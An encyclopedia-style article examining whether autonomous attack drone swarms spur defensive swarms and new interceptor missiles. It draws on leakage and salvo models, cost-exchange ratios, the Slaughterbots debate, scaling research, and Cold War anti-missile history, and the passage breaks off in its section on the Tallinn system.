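# Counter-drone and interceptor arms races: whether autonomous attack swarms bring defensive swarms and new missile interceptors

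## Drones, swarms and interceptors, and how attack is weighed against defence

A counter-drone arms race is a competition in which one side builds drones to attack and the other builds weapons to stop them, each adjusting to what the other has fielded. It continues the contest between missiles and anti-missile systems that the United States and the Soviet Union began in earnest in the 1960s. Cheap electronics gave it its present form by bringing accurate long-range strike within reach of small states and armed groups. Davis (2025), in *Drones and the Changing Character of War*, puts the price of a satellite-navigation receiver at 0.13 per cent of its 1980 level. Some writers on autonomous weapons expect a further round in which states build large numbers of cheap autonomous attack drones, their rivals respond with defensive drones and new interceptor missiles, and the attackers respond in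 turn.

### Attack drones, mass attacks and swarms

A *one-way attack drone* is an uncrewed aircraft that flies to its target and explodes there. The best known is the Iranian Shahed-136, which Russia builds under the name Geran-2. It can fly 2,000 kilometres with 40 kilograms of explosive, according to Neil Hollenbeck and colleagues' *Calculating the Cost-Effectiveness of Russia's Drone Strikes*, a study from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank in Washington. Its price is uncertain. The study's estimate is $35,000, midway between the lowest published estimate ($20,000) and the more common figure of $50,000. A British analyst who had inspected the parts of a captured drone put it closer to $80,000.

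A basic Shahed follows a route that its crew enters before launch. Several hundred launched in one night make a *mass attack*, which means many weapons launched together, whether or not they coordinate. In a *swarm*, the drones coordinate with one another and no person steers each one. *Drone Swarm Technologies* (2023), a US Government Accountability Office briefing, sets the minimum for a swarm at three drones. Stacie Pettyjohn, defence programme director at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, told The Cipher Brief, a security news site, that drones that coordinate might replace one another or send a wave against air defences in their way.

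If defenders shoot down all ten drones bound for a power station, a mass attack has no way to replace them, whereas a swarm could divert drones from elsewhere. Common usage often blurs this distinction. Even the CSIS researchers write of "swarms" of Shaheds, and *The UK's Defence Investment Plan Has a Lethal Drone Swarm Vision*, a commentary from the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI) in London, complains that people invoke swarming with little understanding of what is possible today. Scientific American's *How Drone Swarms Work* distinguishes swarms by their ability to identify targets and operate without continuous human steering. A single drone could meet both criteria, so they measure autonomy but not coordination. Autonomy and coordination can each occur without the other. For example, a drone may recognise a parked bomber through its own camera while exchanging no data with the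 drones beside it.

A *defensive swarm* is a group of drones that coordinate to stop attacking drones. Allen (2026), in *Game-Theoretic Drone Swarm Defense*, a study from MIT Lincoln Laboratory, divides the job into assigning defenders to intruders and steering each defender through the middle part of its flight. A soldier who launches one interceptor drone and guides it by video does both by hand, without a swarm.

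### The layers of a defence

Armies have shot down aircraft and missiles for decades but struggle against small drones. Pettyjohn and Campbell (2025), in *Countering the Swarm*, point out that most air-defence radars are designed to detect fast, high-flying jets, and that drones are cheap enough to arrive in repeated waves. To stop a drone, a crew usually has minutes to complete a *kill chain*: detect the drone, locate and track it, identify it as hostile, choose a weapon, fire, and check whether a second shot is necessary.

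Detection is often the hardest step. Radar gives accurate positions and can follow many targets, but it transmits, so an enemy can find and attack it. Cameras and microphones transmit nothing and cost less, but their data is less precise. Ukraine has mounted microphones on mobile-phone towers to pick up the sound of Shahed engines.

Once a crew has found the drone, jamming is among the cheapest ways to stop it, since it uses no ammunition. A jammer cuts the radio link to the pilot. Spoofing sends the drone off course by feeding it false satellite signals. Neither works well against a drone that steers by its own camera or trails a fibre-optic cable back to its operator. Machine guns and anti-aircraft cannon are also cheap to fire, but they reach only a few kilometres, so a large country needs many of them. An *interceptor drone*, which rams the attacker or blows up beside it, can protect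 a larger area.

An *interceptor missile* is a guided missile that destroys an incoming aircraft, drone or missile. The American Patriot and THAAD systems fire such missiles, mainly to stop ballistic missiles, which arrive at several kilometres a second. Peter Mitchell, a US Army air-defence officer, argues in Modern War Institute's *The Indispensable Interceptor* that nothing cheap can do that. Lasers and high-power microwaves need no interceptor. Mitchell puts the promised cost of a laser shot at a few dollars. Pettyjohn and Campbell rate microwaves the technology most capable of defeating swarms, though in September 2025 they were still urging the Pentagon to move microwave weapons into regular procurement. Shelters and dispersal reduce the harm from whatever gets through. No single system stops every kind of drone, so defenders use several together.

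### How many weapons get through

*Leakage* is the share or number of attacking weapons that get past the defence. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, give a formula for a single round of fire, which they take from a textbook by Alan Washburn and Moshe Kress:

expected hits = Q × A × (1 − P)^(D/A)

A is the number of attacking weapons and D the number of interceptors, so there are D/A interceptors for each attacker. P is the chance that one interceptor hits, so 1 − P is the chance that it misses. An attacking weapon gets through only if every interceptor aimed at it misses, and the chance of that is (1 − P) raised to the power D/A. Multiplying this by A gives the expected number of weapons that get through. Q is the chance that a weapon that gets through hits its target.

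Suppose Q = 1 and P = 0.7, and a defender with 200 interceptors fires two at each of 100 attackers. Both interceptors miss with probability 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, so on average 9 weapons get through. If both sides build ten times as many, 1,000 attackers meet 2,000 interceptors and 9 per cent still get through, which is now 90 weapons. To bring the number back to about 9, the defender would need four interceptors for each attacker, or 4,000 in all. That is twenty times the original stock, against an attack ten times the original size. Garfinkel and Dafoe conclude that growth on both sides probably keeps favouring the attacker in missile defence, though they find it plausible that with defensive swarms it would eventually favour the defender.

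The formula makes three strong assumptions: the defender spreads its fire evenly, an interceptor can hit only the weapon it was aimed at, and one miss doesn't make another more likely. The last is doubtful, since a manoeuvre or a jammer that defeats one interceptor may well defeat the second. The formula also allows only one round of fire, which understates the defence. If the defender has time to see what its first shots did, 100 interceptors leave 30 attackers flying and 30 more leave 9, so 130 interceptors achieve what would take 200 in a single round. Cheaper layers of defence save even more interceptors. If jamming diverts 40 of the 100 drones and guns bring down half of the rest, firing one interceptor at each of the 30 surviving drones leaves the same 9.

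The formula also sets no limit on how many targets a defence can engage at once. Wayne Hughes, a naval analyst, made that limit the centre of his *salvo model*, which Hughes (1992), in *The Value of Warship Attributes in Missile Combat*, applied to ships that fire missiles at each other:

ships out of action = (well-aimed missiles fired − missiles shot down) ÷ hits needed to disable one ship

The result cannot fall below zero or exceed the number of ships present, and a matching equation gives the other side's losses. Armstrong (2006), in *Effective Attacks In The Salvo Combat Model*, considers a ship that can shoot down three missiles and is out of action after three hits. Three missiles do no damage, a fourth does a third of the damage needed, six put the ship out of action, and a seventh is wasted. An attacker with six missiles and two such ships as targets should fire all six at one ship,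 because three at each would do no damage.

Hughes wrote his model for navies, but Davis argues that it fits drones as well. Like missiles, drones arrive in discrete waves, each can do heavy damage, and defenders can shoot them down on the way. Frederick Lanchester's older equations, devised during the First World War, instead treat combat as a steady stream of fire in which each shot does a little damage. An attack with more weapons than the defence can engage at once is a *saturation* attack. In Hughes's model, the defence stops every weapon up to that limit and lets the rest through. In the first formula, leakage begins with the first few drones. Real defences probably fall between the two, letting a few weapons through in small attacks and many more once the radars and crews have too much to track. Armstrong's version of the salvo model adds chance and also blurs the limit, since an attack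 that looks just large enough on paper may well fail.

Neither model can forecast a battle. Hughes cites a test by T. R. Beall in which simple equations reproduced the outcomes of historical naval battles once the analyst knew how many ships had fought, when they had opened fire and how often they had hit. Without that knowledge, Hughes concluded, even a complex model fails. Such models are useful for showing which quantities matter, and Hughes considered numbers the most consistent advantage. A side with half as many ships reaches parity only if each of its ships has twice the striking power, defensive fire and ability to absorb hits.

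### What it costs to stop one weapon

The *cost-exchange ratio* is what the defender spends to stop one attacking weapon, divided by what that weapon cost the attacker. When the ratio is below 1, the defender spends less than the attacker. To use round, illustrative figures, if two $4,000 interceptor drones stop a $35,000 attack drone, the ratio is 8,000 ÷ 35,000, or about 0.23. If the defender uses two $4 million missiles instead, it is about 229.

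The uncertain price of a Shahed does not change which side each ratio favours. At $20,000 a drone, the first ratio is 0.4 and the second is 400; at $80,000, they are 0.1 and 100. Decoys matter more. Russia mixes cheap imitations into its raids, and spending two interceptor drones on a $3,500 decoy gives a ratio of 2.3. Published ratios therefore vary widely depending on which attacking weapon the analyst assumes. News reports on the fighting in the Red Sea compare a $2 million US Navy missile with a $2,000 drone used by the Houthis, the armed movement that controls much of Yemen, for a ratio of 1,000. *Calculating The True Value of Air Defence*, from NATO's Joint Air Power Competence Centre (JAPCC), gives a range of 2 to 100 because its prices for Houthi weapons start at $30,000 and include missiles.

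The cost ratio between interceptor and target leaves out the value of what the defence protects. Wes Rumbaugh makes this objection in CSIS's *Cost and Value in Air and Missile Defense Intercepts* with the example of the destroyer USS *Gravely*, whose crew shot down a Houthi cruise missile with a rapid-fire gun. The gun rounds were probably cheaper than the missile, so the ratio was excellent, but the missile had come within a mile of a $2 billion ship. Mitchell likewise compares a $4 million Patriot missile with a $2.5 billion destroyer and the lives of its crew. Both are right that a commander who can save the ship should fire. But the cost ratio still matters in an arms race, because the attacker can send another drone the next day. Rumbaugh accepts that the United States cannot go on intercepting Houthi missiles indefinitely, and sees interceptors as giving it time to end the threat by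 other means.

Money is also a poor guide to how fast factories can make interceptors. Lockheed Martin made about 600 of the most advanced Patriot missiles in 2025, according to Just Security, a law and policy journal, while Ukraine fired about 700 in four months of the following winter. No budget could have closed that gap within the winter. *Magazine depth*, the number of interceptors a defender can fire before running out, therefore affects how it should use them. Suppose the defender in the earlier example, with 200 interceptors and P = 0.7, faces 100 drones on each of two nights with no resupply. If it fires two interceptors at each drone on the first night, 9 get through, but it has none left for the second night and all 100 get through, for a total of 109. If it fires one at each drone, 30 get through each night, for a total of 60. A defender facing repeated attacks therefore has to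 accept more damage early to save interceptors for later.

### Arms races and the incentive to strike first

The *offence-defence balance* is how much it costs to attack successfully compared with defending successfully. It depends heavily on what counts as success. A drone raid that fails to close an airbase may still drive a city's residents into shelters, so defence against the same drones can be strong for one purpose and weak for another.

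The political scientist Robert Jervis linked this balance to war and peace in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978). He described a *security dilemma*, in which much of what a state does to make itself safer makes others less safe, even when none of them wishes to attack. Britain before 1914 needed a navy to keep its shipping lanes open, but that navy could also seize Germany's colonies and cut off its trade. Jervis argued that the dilemma eases when defence is cheaper than attack, and when states can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones, so that buying defensive weapons alarms nobody. Interceptors meet the second condition only in part, because they can also reach deep into enemy-held airspace. Mitchell's favourite example of the Patriot's worth is a Russian radar aircraft that a Ukrainian crew shot down 150 kilometres behind the front line.

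*Action-reaction* is the claim that one side's new weapon causes the other side's next one. Jervis explained when such a chain should die out. If each state can restore its security by spending half of what its rival has just added, an extra $100 million on one side draws $50 million from the other, then $25 million from the first, and the total added spending levels off at about $200 million. If each must spend one and a half times what the other added, the steps grow without end, from $100 million to $150 million to $225 million and so on. Jervis tied *arms-race stability*, a condition in which neither side gains by building more weapons, to this ratio. Davis is less hopeful about drones, and invokes Lewis Carroll's Red Queen, in whose country one must run as hard as one can to stay in the same place.

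American planners turned the same comparison into a test for missile defence, under which an added interceptor should cost less than the added missile it stops. Costlow (2022), in *A Curious Criterion*, objects that the test assumes an adversary who knows the true cost ratio and trusts it. The objection is fair, since cost estimates for a single drone can differ widely, but a state can notice that its rival is running out of missiles without knowing the exact ratio.

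*Crisis stability* is a condition in which neither side gains by striking first in a crisis. Suppose two states each have 100 attack drones and a defence that can stop 50 at once, and each drone that gets through destroys one enemy drone on the ground. If one state fires all its drones first, 50 get through and destroy half of its rival's. The rival can then reply with only 50, and the defence stops them all. Both governments can work out this advantage beforehand. If both hide their drones so well that a first strike finds none, 50 drones also get through in the reply, and the advantage of going first is gone. *One Step Back, Two Steps Forward*, an article on ballistic missile defence, argues that defences also cause problems in peacetime, because rivals read a credible shield as a sign that its owner means to attack without fear of punishment, so they add missiles, and the owner then has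 to improve the shield.

A partial improvement in defence could leave states poorer and less safe if attack was strongly favoured to begin with. In the model in *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*, two states choose how much to arm and whether to attack. They do best when defence is far ahead and worst when attack has a middling advantage, because deterrence is then expensive and the wars that do break out are large.

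### Evidence that one weapon led to another

Three questions bear on the prediction in each case, from the anti-missile systems of the 1960s to the wars of 2026. The first is who reacted to whom. A government may buy interceptors because a rival built drones, because a manufacturer wanted the order, or because engineers had begun work years earlier with another threat in mind. Only dates and stated reasons can distinguish these explanations.

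Another is the time between the first use of the attacking weapon in large numbers and the first use of the defence in large numbers. Prototypes and announcements do not count, because a defence that reaches the troops after the attacker has switched to a new weapon is too late.

A high interception rate in the first month is weak evidence that a defence will keep working. A better test is how many weapons get through, and how much the defence costs, after the attacker has had time to fly higher or faster, add decoys or attack in larger numbers.

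## The Slaughterbots dispute and the prediction of defensive swarms

The prediction that attack swarms would bring defensive swarms dates from the mid-2010s. One of its main sources is Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who led the working group behind the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons. In 2014 he wrote "The Coming Swarm", a report for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS). The Nation (2024) quotes a passage in which he expected robotic forces to fight with more mass, coordination and speed than the networked forces of the day.

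Scharre (2015), in *Counter-Swarm*, then considered how to defeat such a force. Besides lasers and machine guns, he listed high-powered microwaves, which might disable a whole swarm at once. Jamming could cut the links between drones so that they no longer worked together. Jamming would fail against drones that coordinate by watching one another, as birds do, unless the defender also blocked their view with something like smoke. A defender might also herd a swarm into a bad position or take it over with false data.

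A second swarm was therefore one of several possible defenses, and Scharre added the condition that it be cheaper or more effective than the attacking swarm. He thought better algorithms might matter more than better aircraft in such a fight, and noted that the US Naval Postgraduate School planned to test a dogfight between two swarms of 50 drones. He also expected other states and armed groups to adopt swarms more eagerly than the American military, which had invested heavily in expensive ships and aircraft. If so, the United States might begin serious work on swarm warfare only in reaction to an enemy.

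### The open letter of 2015

Four months after *Counter-Swarm*, AI and robotics researchers released the *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (2015), hosted by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from powerful technologies. An early count listed 20,171 signatories, including 2,981 AI and robotics researchers (Future of Life Institute, 2015), and the total later passed 34,000. The researchers wrote that if any major military power pushed ahead with AI weapons, a global arms race would be "virtually inevitable", because autonomous weapons, unlike nuclear weapons, need no rare or costly materials and every large military could mass-produce them. They predicted that these weapons would become "the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow" and reach terrorists and warlords through the black market.

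The signatories defined autonomous weapons as those that select and engage targets without human intervention, excluding cruise missiles and drones whose targets a person chooses. A basic Shahed, which flies a pre-set route, would not qualify. The signatories foresaw states copying one another's attack weapons and did not discuss interceptors. But they asked for a ban only on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control, which left room for defensive ones.

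Scharre later objected, in "Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory" (2021), to calling military competition in AI an arms race. He argued that AI is a general-purpose technology and that military spending on it is too small to fit the usual definition, under which rivals increase their arms at an abnormal rate. He was more concerned about speed, and on the 80,000 Hours podcast he raised the possibility of a "flash war" that escalates faster than people can control. His objection applies less to interceptors and attack drones, because observers can count them and a government can build more of one in response to a rival building more of the other.

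### The Slaughterbots exchange

In November 2017 campaigners for a ban released *Slaughterbots*, a short film in which terrorists obtain tiny drones that recognise a face, fly to it and fire an explosive charge into the skull. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, closes the film with an appeal to join the campaign. Scharre attacked it the next month in *Why You Shouldn't Fear 'Slaughterbots'* (2017). He agreed that engineers could build such a drone but rejected four assumptions behind the plot, which Robert Marks, an engineering professor, reprinted in Mind Matters' *Slaughterbots* (2018):

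- governments will mass-produce lethal micro-drones as weapons of mass destruction;
- no effective defence against them exists;
- governments cannot keep military-grade weapons from terrorists;
- terrorists can launch large, coordinated attacks.

In January 2018, Russell replied with Anthony Aguirre, Ariel Conn and Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute in *Why You Should Fear 'Slaughterbots'*. They pointed to the Switchblade, an American anti-personnel drone with a 0.6-metre wingspan that was already in mass production and had a launcher for several at once. In 2016 the US military had released 103 small Perdix drones from three fighter jets, and these coordinated in flight. The Switchblade still needed a radio link to its operator, and the Perdix drones carried no weapons, but Russell and his co-authors expected an arms race to overcome these limits. They argued that governments would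 order far more drones once one operator could launch thousands.

Scharre had written that "every military technology has a countermeasure". The US government was working on ways to shoot, jam, hack and net small drones, and he thought chicken wire could stop the ones in the film. Russell and colleagues did not deny that such methods could work, but they doubted that governments or arms companies would quickly produce defences that were cheap, effective and able to cover a wide area. They cited the Blitz, the German bombing of British cities in 1940 and 1941. Britain urgently needed a countermeasure, yet after nine months and 40,000 bomber sorties its defences were, by their figure, at most 1.5 per cent effective, worse than at the start.

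The two sides were closer on whether terrorists could obtain such drones. Scharre conceded that nobody could stop people from turning hobby drones into crude autonomous weapons, and he was confident only that military-grade ones could be kept from terrorists. Russell's group thought that mass-produced micro-drones would probably cost less than AK-47 rifles. They estimated that the Islamic State's 2015 budget of about $2 billion could have bought millions of them, if they had been available on the black market.

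The last point concerned large, coordinated attacks. Armies have always needed many people to attack on a large scale, and Russell and colleagues argued that autonomy removes this limit because a few people could launch any number of weapons. They called this an "inescapable logical consequence of autonomy". Russell repeated the argument three years later in the podcast *Stuart Russell and Zachary Kallenborn on Drone Swarms* (2021). He compared autonomous weapons to web search, where Google answers billions of queries by adding computers rather than hiring billions of people.

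Scharre replied in *Debating Slaughterbots and the Future of Autonomous Weapons* (2018) that the dispute was as much about sociology and politics as about engineering, since both sides agreed on what was technically feasible. In the preceding weeks, attackers had sent 13 homemade drones against a Russian air base in Syria and three remote-controlled boats against a Saudi-flagged tanker in the Red Sea. In a partial concession, Scharre predicted larger attacks of this kind, with more autonomy and eventually with swarming, but he still thought non-state groups were unlikely to reach the scale of a weapon of mass destruction.

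### How quickly and cheaply a defence must come

Scharre's case depends on governments reacting in time. He told Breaking Defense (2019) that as the threat grows, more people have a reason to invest in countermeasures. This is plausible, but if investment follows the threat, the defence is weakest when the weapon first appears. The reporter suggested that a drone massacre might work only once, as hijacking airliners with box cutters did on 11 September 2001. Even so, one success could kill thousands of people. Nicholas Weaver, a computer-security researcher who also develops low-cost drones, shared the fear of slaughterbots and concluded that governments should fund defensive research early, so that factories can produce the systems quickly when they are needed.

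Russell's side has to assume that the delay is long and that a wide-area defence stays expensive. The Blitz only partly supports the first assumption. It is good evidence that a strong motive doesn't guarantee an effective defence within nine months, but it isn't evidence about what Britain could build in five years. The comparison also understates how hard it is to defend against one-way attack drones. Bombers have to return and fly again, so modest losses add up. A defence that shot down 10 per cent of the bombers on each raid would destroy about two-thirds of the force in ten raids. A one-way drone flies only once, so a defence that stops 10 per cent still lets 90 per cent through, and the next night's attack uses new drones.

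The size of the area to be defended matters even more. Chicken wire over one window costs almost nothing, but the attacker can choose another window. If, to use made-up figures, nets and guns for one public square cost $100,000, a country with 1,000 squares would have to spend $100 million to protect them all, while an attack on one unprotected square with 1,000 drones at $500 each would cost $500,000. In this example a countermeasure exists, as Scharre argues, but the country may not buy enough of it, as Russell argues. The nets would last for years, so frequent attacks would make the comparison less lopsided.

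The war in Ukraine has tested parts of both positions, though with drones that people mostly steer. Several of the methods Scharre listed did appear. Analysts at CNAS (2024) found electronic warfare the most effective way to stop drones there, and both armies also tried wire nets and drones that fight other drones. The attackers then adapted by steering some drones through fibre-optic cable. Choussat (2026), a researcher at the Center for AI Safety, writes that three-quarters of some types of drone never reach their targets. If each drone costs $500, each one that arrives still costs only $2,000. An attacker can easily afford that, so a defence can stop most drones and still fail to discourage the attack.

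Jamming has also pushed the race towards autonomy. Although the prediction has defences follow autonomous attack drones, jamming is a defence that gives attackers a reason to build drones that need no radio link. Zachary Kallenborn, a researcher on unconventional weapons, made this point about jamming in the Future of Life Institute podcast, and Choussat compares the process to bacteria evolving resistance to antibiotics. An article from the Modern War Institute describes drone warfare as a "call-and-response innovation cycle", in which the advantage shifts with the technology and with how well each army adopts it.

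Choussat restates the Slaughterbots argument with Ukraine in mind. He points out that a soldier's drone must tell friend from enemy and find the weak point of an armoured vehicle, whereas a drone for killing civilians only has to recognise a person and fly at them. In his scenario, a larger aircraft scatters thousands of small drones over a city. Some attack at once, while others enter buildings, land and wait for days, using almost no power. Nets would leave gaps, especially if a few drones carried charges to break through. Buildings would often block interceptors' line of fire, and walls would weaken an electromagnetic pulse.

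Nobody has shown that drones can do everything in Choussat's scenario together at the price he expects. A commenter on *Drone WMDs Don't Need Any New Technology*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objected that anyone who wants to kill civilians at random has cheaper methods, such as a rifle, a truck or an attack on a desalination plant. The objection is strong for small terrorist groups but weaker for a state that wants to threaten a whole city, the use that worries Choussat most. He concedes that states have so far had little reason to build indiscriminate drones, because armies want to hit particular targets.

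### When larger numbers help the defender

If both sides build many more drones, the defender could fall further behind or eventually catch up. Garfinkel and Dafoe studied this question for conflict in general. They used a *contest success function*, a formula that gives the attacker's expected result based on what each side invests, and increased both investments while keeping their ratio constant.

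Their simplest example is a ground invasion. The defender must hold ten points along a front, and spreads its troops evenly because it does not know which points the attacker will strike. The attacker masses its troops at a few of them. No more than one unit fits at a point. The attacker breaks through only where it has more than twice the defender's strength, and the force that gets through is the attacking force minus twice the defending force. With equal armies, the results are as follows.

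| Units on each side | Defenders at each point | Points attacked | Units that break through |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 2 | 1.2 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 3 | 1.2 |
| 4 | 0.4 | 4 | 0.8 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 5 | 0 |

As the forces on both sides grow, the attacker benefits at first because it can exploit more thinly held points. Later the defender benefits because it has enough troops to hold every point, while the attacker cannot fit any more into one place. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this pattern *offensive-then-defensive scaling*. Their example is the Normandy landings of 1944, where Allied deception made Germany spread its troops over many possible beaches. They suggest that with far larger armies on both sides, Germany could have defended all the beaches more easily.

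They identify four conditions that together guarantee the pattern:

- *Local defence superiority* means that an attack at a fully defended point achieves almost nothing. In the table, half a unit is enough to stop the largest force that fits at one point.
- *Defensive saturation* means that, with enough investment, the defender can fully defend every point.
- *Gap exploitation* means that at some lower level of investment the attacker is much stronger than the defender at one or more points.
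- *Aggregative success* links the points to the whole. The attack fails if it fails everywhere, and achieves something if it succeeds anywhere.

The attacker's success starts at zero, since there is no attack without investment, and rises once gaps appear in the defence. When the defender has filled every gap, local defence superiority reduces success at each point to almost nothing, and aggregative success does the same for the attack as a whole. The conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so the pattern may also occur when one of them fails.

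Missile defence seems unable to reach saturation, the point at which the defender has closed every gap. Garfinkel and Dafoe take a warship under missile attack and treat each path by which a missile could reach it as a point to defend. Local defence superiority holds because an intercepted missile does no harm, but gaps appear because interceptors sometimes miss. To close every gap, the defender would have to surround the ship with a virtual wall of interceptors, which would get in one another's way or destroy one another, and a ship can carry only so many. Without saturation, the number of missiles that get through keeps growing with the size of the battle, as in the leakage formula.

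Drones might do better for three reasons. They can hover, and so guard a path before an attacker arrives. They can coordinate, so that others fill the gap when one is lost. And a single drone might deal with several attackers in turn. Garfinkel and Dafoe consider it "plausible but far from certain" that these abilities would let a defensive swarm fill the air around a target.

The weapons available in 2026 meet these requirements only in part. An interceptor drone that rams its target is destroyed in the process, so it cannot take on several attackers. Keeping defensive drones in the air is also difficult. A dome of drones two kilometres from a building, with one drone for every 100-metre square, would cover about 25 square kilometres and need about 2,500 drones. Choussat gives the flight time of a small drone with an explosive payload as about 15 minutes, so the defender would have to launch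 10,000 drones an hour to maintain the dome. An attacker who sent 20 drones through one square would still outnumber the defender there. Drones that wait on the ground until a sensor detects the attack would save most of this effort, but they need enough warning to take off and reach the right place.

Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, like the leakage formula, has only one round, so it cannot represent several waves of attack or the arrival of reinforcements. They suspected that more rounds would not usually change the pattern, but had not explored this in depth. They wrote when military drone swarms were experimental, and did not know whether defensive swarms would matter more than guns or area-denial weapons. If guns are the main defense, the result on swarms is less relevant. They drew no conclusion about what their result means for peace between states, because scholars disagree about whether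 an advantage for the attacker makes war more likely.

Garfinkel and Dafoe also assume what the prediction is meant to establish, that a defensive swarm would be the main defence, and then examine what happens as both swarms grow. Their model therefore can't show whether a government would choose a defensive swarm over nets, guns or jamming. They measure growth by the number of drones and consider only a single target. A state with 50 power stations may need a swarm near each one, while its enemy can send a single swarm to any of them.

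In *Artificial Intelligence, Foresight, and the Offense-Defense Balance* (2019), Garfinkel and Dafoe explain why they focus on growth in the number of existing weapons rather than on new kinds of weapon, a distinction they take from the political scientist Samuel Huntington. Britain's first dreadnought battleship was a new kind of weapon, while the race with Germany to build more dreadnoughts was a matter of quantity. Garfinkel and Dafoe consider growth in quantity easier to forecast, because armies learn how to use a new weapon partly by trial and error. Before 1914, most analysts failed to see how far machine guns and barbed wire had strengthened the defence. Since 2019, drones have both grown in number and changed in kind. Switching from radio control to fibre-optic cable alters the chance that a defence works at all, which a model of growing numbers does not capture.

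### Large drones against modern air defences

The arguments so far assume that drones favour the attacker, at least at first. Calcara, Gilli and colleagues (2022), in *Will the Drone Always Get Through?*, tested that belief for large armed drones. Their title alludes to the British politician Stanley Baldwin, who told Parliament in 1932 that "the bomber will always get through". Calcara and colleagues complained that scholars had assumed drones had an advantage and argued about its consequences without checking whether it existed.

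Their evidence comes from radar engineering and air-defence practice, not from a comparison of wars. They included only drones with a take-off weight above 600 kilograms, such as the Turkish Bayraktar TB2, the American MQ-9A Reaper and the Iranian Shahed-129. This limit excludes the Shahed-136, which weighs about 200 kilograms. They asked whether such drones could avoid detection or arrive in numbers too large for an integrated air defence, which they define as a network of ground and airborne radars, fighter aircraft and missiles with different ranges.

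They distinguish making attack *easier* from making it *easy*. If a new technology cuts the distance at which radar detects an aircraft from 300 kilometres to 200, the attacker gains, but the defence still has time to react. A cut from 130 kilometres to 30 may leave the defence too little time. They examine three supposed advantages of current drones and find none sufficient against a modern defence.

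- **Small size.** A TB2 has a wingspan of 12 metres and a Reaper 20 metres, against 9.5 metres for an F-16 fighter. Nor does size alone determine how strongly an aircraft reflects radar, since its shape, its angle to the beam and the radar's frequency matter more. Detection range is also insensitive to the strength of the reflection. Under the standard radar equation it varies with the fourth root, so a drone that reflects a tenth as much energy is still visible at 56 per cent of the distance.
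- **Slow flight.** Radars often filter out slow objects as unlikely threats, but operators can change the filter. Slowness also gives the defence time. A drone flying at 200 kilometres an hour takes nine minutes to cover 30 kilometres, against two minutes for a jet at 900.
- **Low altitude.** The Earth's curvature hides low aircraft, and the remedy is to raise the radar. Over flat ground, a radar 10 metres up can see a drone at 100 metres from about 54 kilometres away. On a 100-metre hill the distance is about 82 kilometres, and from an aircraft at 9,000 metres it is more than 400.

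Calcara and colleagues conclude that current large drones will not succeed systematically against a state with an integrated air defence. This fits the 2020 war over Nagorno-Karabakh. According to the Modern War Institute article, drones gave Azerbaijan a significant advantage in that war because Armenia had limited defences. Calcara and colleagues make no specific prediction about future drones that are stealthy, or numerous enough to saturate a defence. They warn against assuming that drones will improve while air defences do not, since sensors and data processing are improving too.

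Their result supports Scharre's claim that countermeasures exist, but not that they are cheap, because they deliberately left the relative cost of attack and defence out of their measure. A successful defence can be expensive. By their figures, the Soviet Union spent $30 billion on surface-to-air missile launchers in the 1950s and 1960s, fifteen times the cost of the Manhattan Project. Those missiles made high-altitude flight too dangerous even for the best American bombers.

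Calcara and colleagues left out small drones because their short range and light payloads limit them to tactical effects at most. In Ukraine, those effects have together made it hard for either army to advance. Meduza's *How drones came to decide the war in Ukraine* (2026) describes a front on which neither army can clear the other's drone operators from a wide area. Drones spot any force that gathers for an attack and strike its vehicles and soldiers in the open, so an advance of a hundred metres can take days or weeks to prepare. Drones that are hard to stop in the air have therefore helped whichever army is holding ground.

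## Anti-missile defence and multiple warheads, 1957–1985

The record of attackers and defenders responding to each other is much longer for ballistic missiles than for drones. The US government has declassified many of its papers from the period, so researchers can compare the reasons officials gave in private with the dates on which they acted, though Soviet papers are scarcer.

### Nike-Zeus, Nike-X and Galosh

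The US Army began work on Nike-Zeus, an interceptor missile with a nuclear warhead, in 1955. It had little money for the project until October 1957, when the Soviet Union launched the first satellite, Sputnik, on a rocket that could also have carried a bomb to the United States. Spending then rose from a few million dollars a year to $237 million in the 1959 budget. These figures come from the *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Johnson*, written in late 1966.

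The new missiles also made an existing defence useless. In the 1950s the United States had built a nationwide network of fighters, anti-aircraft missiles and radars to stop Soviet bombers. The network could not stop intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs), which could destroy it. According to the National Academies' *Strategic Defensive Arms Control*, the government stopped expanding the network in the early 1960s and later dismantled most of it.

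In 1959 the Army asked for 120 Nike-Zeus batteries with 50 missiles each, at a cost of $13–14 billion. It planned to fire three missiles at each attacking warhead, so the 6,000 interceptors could have engaged at most 2,000 warheads, at nearly $7 million per warhead. One battery would have run out of missiles after 16 warheads. In practice it would have been overwhelmed sooner, because its radars turned mechanically and could follow only a few targets at once. Decoys were another problem, because a light balloon flies just like a heavy warhead in space, where there is no air to slow it. Zeus was so slow that crews would have had to launch it while the target was still in space. President Eisenhower refused to put it into production.

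Its successor, Nike-X, dealt with both weaknesses. Its radars steered their beams electronically and could track many more objects. The Sprint missile climbed 80,000 feet in ten seconds, so crews could wait until the atmosphere had separated the light decoys from the warheads. But a Sprint battery protected only the area within about 25 miles, and an attacker could explode bombs outside it and let the wind carry the fallout in. In 1965 the Pentagon therefore added Spartan, a missile with a range of more than 400 nautical miles that would attack warheads in space. McNamara noted that if the Army had built Zeus in 1959, it would have had to remove most of the system almost before it worked.

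The Soviet Union paraded its own interceptor, which NATO called Galosh, in Moscow in 1964 and began building launchers around the city. McNamara expected 96 launchers by about 1971, and possibly 128, but the Soviet Union stopped at 64. The US Air Force had already sped up its work on decoys in 1961, alongside new intelligence estimates of Soviet anti-missile work, according to CSIS's *Countermeasures, Penetration Aids, and Missile Defense*. By late 1966 the United States had spent about $1.2 billion over five or six years on getting its missiles through a defence that was not yet operating.

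### The Tallinn system

American analysts also saw launch sites being built across the north-western approaches to the Soviet Union, and called them the Tallinn system after the Estonian capital. By late 1966 they had identified at least 22 complexes. The intelligence agencies disagreed about their purpose. The layout and radars suggested a defence against high-flying bombers, but American bombers such as the B-52 could fly in underneath it. Some analysts doubted that the Soviet Union would pay for an air defence with such a gap, and concluded that the system must be meant at least partly to stop missiles.

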